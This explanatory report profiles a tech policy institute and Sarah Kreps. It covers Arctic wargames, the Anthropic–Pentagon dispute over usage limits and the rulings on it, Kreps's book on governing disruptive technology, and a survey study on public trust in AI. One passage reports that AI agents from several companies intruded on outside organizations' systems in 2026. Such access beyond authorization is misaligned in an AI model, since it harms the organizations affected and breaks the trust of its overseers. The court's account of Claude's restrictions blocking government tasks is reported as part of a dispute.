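Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands far north of the mainland, is a natural setting for such an exercise. Under a 1920 treaty, Norway governs the islands but must let citizens of the other signatories do business there, and nobody may use the islands for warlike purposes. The islands also depend on undersea cables, one of which failed in 2022. Cable damage is difficult to handle in a crisis because officials may have to respond before they know whether the cause was an accident or sabotage.

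In March 2026 the institute hosted a second simulation, Polar Frontlines, on the changing balance of security in the Arctic. The Homeland Defense Institute at the US Air Force Academy funded it. The Homeland Defense Institute had already joined two other centers in December 2024 to start a series of research workshops connected with Arctic Edge, the American military's annual Arctic training exercise, according to the Ted Stevens Center for Arctic Security Studies' *HDI, CASP, and TSC partner to launch ARCTIC EDGE research workshops* (2024).

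The institute has published little about either event, and its announcements do not give the scenario, the players, their decisions or the lessons the organizers drew. By the time of Polar Frontlines, President Trump had renewed his bid for Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. It is not known whether the organizers' scenario took allied unity for granted, an assumption that would have been out of date.

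A similar exercise at the US Army War College shows how such events can work. 19FortyFive, a defense news site, described a two-day negotiation over the future government of the Arctic in which student teams represented different countries. Everyone received the same account of the international situation, and each team also had confidential instructions on its government's interests and the concessions it could not make. Like real diplomats, the players had to work out what the others wanted while hiding some of their own aims.

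Like the tabletop exercises planned for the chip study, this kind of simulation can expose gaps in a plan, and players may try responses the designers had not considered. A single simulation cannot show how likely a crisis is or what real leaders would do, because the designers choose the starting conditions and the players risk nothing by being wrong.

Researchers can get firmer evidence by running the same game many times and changing one condition. Bélanger uses wargames in his research on the causes of nuclear escalation and the effect of sleep on decisions, according to NATO Defense College's *Jean-François Belanger*. To test the effect of sleep, a researcher could give rested and tired players the same crisis and compare their choices. Nothing suggests that the institute designed its Arctic simulations this way, and two exercises with different names and funders would be hard to compare.

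Even a single workshop can be useful to outsiders if the organizers write it up. In October 2025 Harvard's Belfer Center and Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute held a one-day workshop on possible futures for the Arctic up to 2050. In their report, the Belfer Center's *Arctic Governance, Geopolitics, and Security*, the organizers aimed to identify the main forces at work and the greatest uncertainties, and said they had not sought a consensus. The Brooks Tech Policy Institute has not said whether participants in the London exercise reached a consensus, despite the exercise's name.

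### The exercise for congressional staff

In early 2026 Lushenko and Carter helped guide a national security simulation for congressional staff from both parties at the US Capitol Visitor Center. The institute did not say who organized it or describe the threat. Its only reported role was to provide Lushenko and Carter, who have military experience and could tell the players whether their choices were realistic.

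This was nevertheless one of the fellows' most direct contacts with lawmaking. Congressional staff draft bills and brief the members who vote on them, and many have never had to manage a military or cyber emergency. An exercise can show them where officials lack the legal authority or money to act, gaps that Congress can fill.

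## The institute on AI: research, regulation and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the United States military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which barred the armed forces and their contractors from using its models.

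On March 20 the Cornell Tech Policy Institute posted that the dispute fell "squarely in our wheelhouse" because it raised questions about what AI systems should and should not do. Neither that post nor an earlier one sharing a news report on the dispute took a side. In an interview that June, Kreps was skeptical of Anthropic's position but did not defend the Pentagon's punishment of the company.

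### The dispute and the courts

Anthropic had gone further into military work than its rivals. As the dispute came to a head, Wildeford wrote in the commentary *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that Claude was the only leading AI system known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. The military used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations under a $200 million contract.

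In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth formally applied the label on March 3, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to a timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

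Two courts have since disagreed about whether the supply chain risk designation was legal. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Lin permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, a distinction that Popular AI considered central to the ruling (*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

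On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case brought under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term that officials considered essential, not because the company favored more AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

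On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. Since 2018, the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch in three major cases.

### Kreps on who controls the technology

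Claude is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The capabilities that help a company search its files can help an intelligence agency search for targets, so a developer cannot easily sell one use and withhold the other. Kreps discussed this problem with the podcast host Zachary Karabell in The Progress Network's *Why AI and Drones Won't Bring the Apocalypse*.

Kreps found Anthropic's objections "a bit surprising" because the company had been working with the Pentagon and Palantir, a military software contractor, since 2024. She wondered what its leaders had expected. She compared the dispute with Google's 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, after about 3,000 employees objected. In her view, Google could leave because no other company was ready to take its place. Anthropic's refusal had less force because OpenAI stepped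 in at once, and many other companies would have done so if OpenAI had not.

Karabell compared Anthropic to an inventor who sells light bulbs but forbids customers to switch them on between midnight and two. Kreps accepted the comparison and added another, to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Many of its scientists opposed using the bomb on Japan, and the government told them the decision was no longer theirs. Kreps thought national security gave the Pentagon the same advantage over Anthropic. She suggested that a company uncomfortable with military uses should stay out of military work from the start.

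The record points against the idea behind Kreps's surprise, that Anthropic joined a military project and then had second thoughts. According to Wildeford, Anthropic's two limits were in the contract from the beginning, and the Pentagon accepted them before changing its mind. The appeals court's account is consistent with this. It says Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept the two prohibitions, and Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" later. Kreps's advice to stay out would also hurt the military, because the Pentagon would have fewer suppliers if companies followed it.

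The Pentagon argued that only the Constitution and the law should limit how the armed forces use their tools, a principle that Wildeford called "entirely defensible" even though he opposed the Pentagon's methods. On this view, a missile manufacturer does not choose targets, and if every supplier could veto the uses it disliked, company boards would be shaping military doctrine. The appeals court added that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation overseas. Wildeford had written in February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, which may conflict with the court's account.

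None of this explains why the Pentagon went beyond ending the contract. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), a commentary from a British foreign policy think tank, pointed out that sellers often restrict how customers use a technology and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Hegseth had also appeared to threaten to stop the Pentagon's suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic, which could have cut the company off from the chips and cloud computing it needs. Kreps saw the availability of other suppliers as a weakness in Anthropic's position, but it also weakens the Pentagon's case, because if OpenAI could do the work, the department had little need to punish Anthropic for declining it.

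In the short term, Claude may have been harder to replace than Kreps implied. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove it, and the military reportedly used Anthropic's models in strikes on Iran just after President Trump announced the break. The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act also suggests that officials thought they needed Claude. As Wildeford noted, officials were contradicting themselves by labeling the company a supply chain danger while threatening to use a law that would apply because it was essential to national defense.

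A more basic flaw in the light bulb comparison is that it ignores reliability. A bulb works as well at one in the morning as at noon, but Claude may be good enough to summarize intelligence for an analyst who checks the results and still make too many mistakes to choose a target alone. Amodei gave this lack of reliability as a reason for refusing to supply fully autonomous weapons.

Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, would go further and have government agencies ban generative AI from controlling any weapon. According to O'Brien's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation*, she nevertheless blamed Anthropic for half of the trouble because she thought it had exaggerated what its technology could do. She blamed the Pentagon for the other half, for dismissing the people who might have advised it against bad uses of technology.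 Her view is a useful check on Kreps's because it separates who should decide from whether the technology is fit for the job.

Kreps also said that judges had accepted national security as a more or less decisive argument. Lin's August ruling went against that pattern, but the appeals court came close to it a month later when it left the president and the secretary of defense to balance the risks.

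### *Harnessing Disruption*

Kreps also draws the comparison with the atomic bomb in her book, *Harnessing Disruption*. She argues that breakthrough technologies arrive before the rules for them, and that societies then respond in a recognizable cycle. A technology emerges, early warnings surface, a crisis hits, the problem reaches the political agenda, and institutions form a response. She thinks policymakers who know where they are in the cycle can act before the damage becomes irreversible.

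It is unclear whether *Harnessing Disruption* is out. Booktopia, an Australian bookseller, listed the audiobook for June 2, 2026, and the hardback for October 1, 2026, while the German bookseller Schweitzer expects the hardback around January 5, 2027. Karabell was still calling the book forthcoming in the interview, which The Progress Network released on June 3, so the audiobook had probably missed its date. The later dates may apply to different markets, or the publisher may have postponed the book.

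Nuclear arms control is Kreps's example of a successful response, and its history fits the five stages well. Scientists built the bomb in secret before governments had begun to think about how to control it, and some of the scientists gave early warnings. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made arms control more urgent. The two governments agreed to a partial test ban in 1963, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and the first limits on their own arsenals in 1972, but they did not give the weapons up. Kreps told Karabell that the value of nuclear weapons as a deterrent had made it impossible to get countries to agree not to develop them.

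Social media is her example of a response that came too late or failed. The platforms spread around the world before anyone understood their effect on democracy. The crisis was probably Russia's interference in the 2016 American election, which led to years of congressional hearings. But Congress passed no comprehensive law, and the companies continued to write most of their own rules.

Private companies develop AI and sell it to the public, as they do with social media but not nuclear weapons. A nuclear program also needs rare materials and large plants that inspectors can look for, while a government would find it much harder to confirm that a rival had stopped training an AI model. If those differences explain why the response to nuclear weapons worked and the response to social media did not, the precedent for AI is discouraging. The publisher, more hopefully, says the book makes a case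 for "cautious optimism".

Events in 2026 could fit the cycle's third and fourth stages. Over several months, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on outside organizations' systems. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Amodei and other industry leaders then called for slower development, and that Trump rejected the idea. In the terms of Kreps's book, the intrusions could be the crisis and the argument that followed could be agenda-setting. The intrusions could also be further early warnings before something worse, and the publisher's summaries give no rule for deciding between these interpretations.

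The theory's main weakness is that it allows for success, delay and failure, so almost any history can be made to fit it after the event. To test it fairly, Kreps would have to say in advance what counts as a crisis and how soon a response should follow. She would also need to include the technologies that, according to the book's description, society absorbed without much trouble.

Effective regulation that arrived before any crisis would count strongly against the cycle as a guide to AI, because it would show that societies can skip a stage. So would a first crisis so severe that institutions had no chance to respond. Kreps takes comfort in the many predicted disasters that never happened, including those she predicted from drones, but that record is weak evidence about a disaster that could happen only once.

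### Moratoriums, early rules and warnings of doom

In the interview, Kreps was more pessimistic about international rules than the description of her book suggests. She called AI governance "close to impossible", because nobody has an economic interest in observing a moratorium and governments cannot be sure their rivals are complying. She recalled that Elon Musk had proposed a pause in AI development, then decided to speed up his own work when no one else seemed likely to stop.

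Her research on drones gave her another reason for doubt. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among governments to limit exports of missiles and large drones, worked fairly well against the armed drones it covered. Manufacturers responded with smaller, cheaper drones that fell below the limit, and these became common. A rule for AI models above a certain size could have a similar effect if developers made smaller models just as capable. The bans on chemical and biological weapons have held better, but Kreps thought that might be because armies found the weapons of little use. In the First World War, gas sometimes blew back onto the soldiers who released it.

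Amodei's call for a slower pace is some evidence against Kreps's view of the companies' incentives, since Anthropic profits from rapid progress. However, it is easier for a company to propose restraint than to practice it alone. Trump replied that whoever wins in AI wins overall, which is the kind of reasoning Kreps expected to defeat a moratorium.

She was also critical of the European Union's AI Act, a broad law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses. She thought it had come too early because the worst fears had not come true and Europe had fallen far behind in an industry that was driving American economic growth. Her argument needs more support than she gave it, since the act took effect only in August 2024, when the leading American companies already had a large advantage in money and computing power. She did present the choice as a trade-off that countries could reasonably make differently.

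Kreps instead proposed breaking the problem into parts. She described a meeting at a large technology company where 30 experts named 30 different issues as the most important in AI, from deepfakes to job losses. She concluded that separate groups should handle separate problems. This approach would suit deepfakes and discrimination, which call for different expertise and probably different laws. It would work less well for a general-purpose model, which can contribute to many of these harms at once. She did not discuss whether governments should license such models before release.

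Kreps and Rao may have developed these ideas further in their paper on AI regulation, which the Jain Family Institute was funding in 2024. It is not clear whether they have published it or what framework it proposes.

Kreps most sharply criticized confident predictions of catastrophe. By her account, Amodei warned in 2023 of disaster within two years, then moved the date to 2027 when 2025 came. She distinguished risk, where people can estimate probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot, and said new technologies involve uncertainty. She argued that if leaders keep giving dates for disasters that don't happen, they will lose the serious and reasonable people they need to support regulation.

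In the same conversation, however, Kreps suggested that alarming forecasts about terrorism and drones may have helped prevent the events they described by putting people on guard. She admitted that it is hard to tell whether a failed forecast was mistaken or helped prevent the event, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing optimism from past warnings.

She was more willing to forecast how AI itself would develop. She doubted that agents would change as much as the arrival of ChatGPT had, and found it hard to believe that AI was still in its steepest period of improvement. She predicted that a conversation about AI in five or even ten years would still be recognizable. These remarks came before the summer's intrusions became known. The intrusions weaken the case for both her doubts about agents and her claim that the worst fears had not been realized, though they do not settle how much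 agents will change society.

### The trust paradox

Research on AI by Kreps and the institute's fellows concerns public opinion, institutions and military use. It does not seem to include technical safety research, such as testing models for dangerous behavior or training them to avoid it. In one study of public opinion, Kreps ran an experiment with Julie George, Lushenko and Rao to find out whether people would support uses of AI that they did not trust. They ran it in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

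In *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* (2023), Kreps, George and colleagues surveyed 1,008 Americans, using quotas to match the population by age, gender, race and location. Each person read several short descriptions of an AI system and rated, on a five-point scale, how far they supported its use and how far they trusted it. The researchers randomly varied four features:

- the field, which was driverless cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance or social media moderation
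- the degree of human control
- the system's accuracy, from 85 to 99 percent
- who regulated it

This gave 135 possible combinations. Because each person saw randomly chosen combinations, the researchers could estimate each feature's effect separately. The paper reports four descriptions per person, but its 5,040 observations work out to five.

Support was higher than trust in every field. The gap was widest for police surveillance, at 5.9 percent of the scale, followed by armed drones at 5.4 percent, and narrowest for social media moderation, at 4.5 percent. Accuracy had the largest effect. Support was about 0.4 points higher for a system that was right 99 percent of the time than for one right 85 percent of the time. Removing human control lowered support by about 0.13 points. Whether government, industry or users did the regulating made no detectable difference.

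"Paradox" is a strong word for these results. A gap of 5 percent is only about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. In the comparison case, a car under full human control, support averaged 3.27 and trust 3.10, both slightly above the neutral midpoint. The typical respondent was mildly favorable on both questions, although some individuals may have embraced a technology they distrusted.

The researchers ran a second experiment to find out what explained these attitudes. Participants read about AI either helping or replacing human judgment in drones, cars or social media moderation, while a control group read only a general sentence about advances in AI. Reading about AI replacing human social media moderators reduced support by 18.5 percent and trust by 18.7 percent compared with the control group.

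Four beliefs helped explain the responses: that the benefits outweigh the risks, that better safeguards will come, that AI can do the job efficiently, and that people who do not use it will miss out. Transparency had no significant effect. The researchers acknowledged that this experiment did not directly measure the gap between support and trust. They also focused on social media moderation, where the gap was smallest, so the four beliefs may not explain the larger gap for police surveillance.

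Two of the five fields, police surveillance and weapons, are close to uses that Anthropic later refused to allow. Police surveillance was the only field that drew significantly more support than driverless cars, though a respondent who approved of it might still have objected to mass surveillance. The evidence on weapons is mixed. Full autonomy made systems less popular in general, but in the second experiment people were more favorable to drones when AI replaced human judgment than when it assisted human judgment. The researchers suggested that some respondents may not have known that a human still has to authorize drone strikes.

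*Beyond the machine*, a later paper on public trust in AI, takes up the paradox and describes it as a tension between people's calculations of risk and benefit and their underlying reservations, often about privacy, bias and control.

Opinion polls from 2026 show that those reservations are now widespread. Hendrix reported that in five national surveys, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded their questions differently, and none of these figures measures both trust and support. Someone can want slower development and still use AI every day, which would be close to the pattern that Kreps and her colleagues described, but researchers would have to ask the same people about both to know whether this is common.
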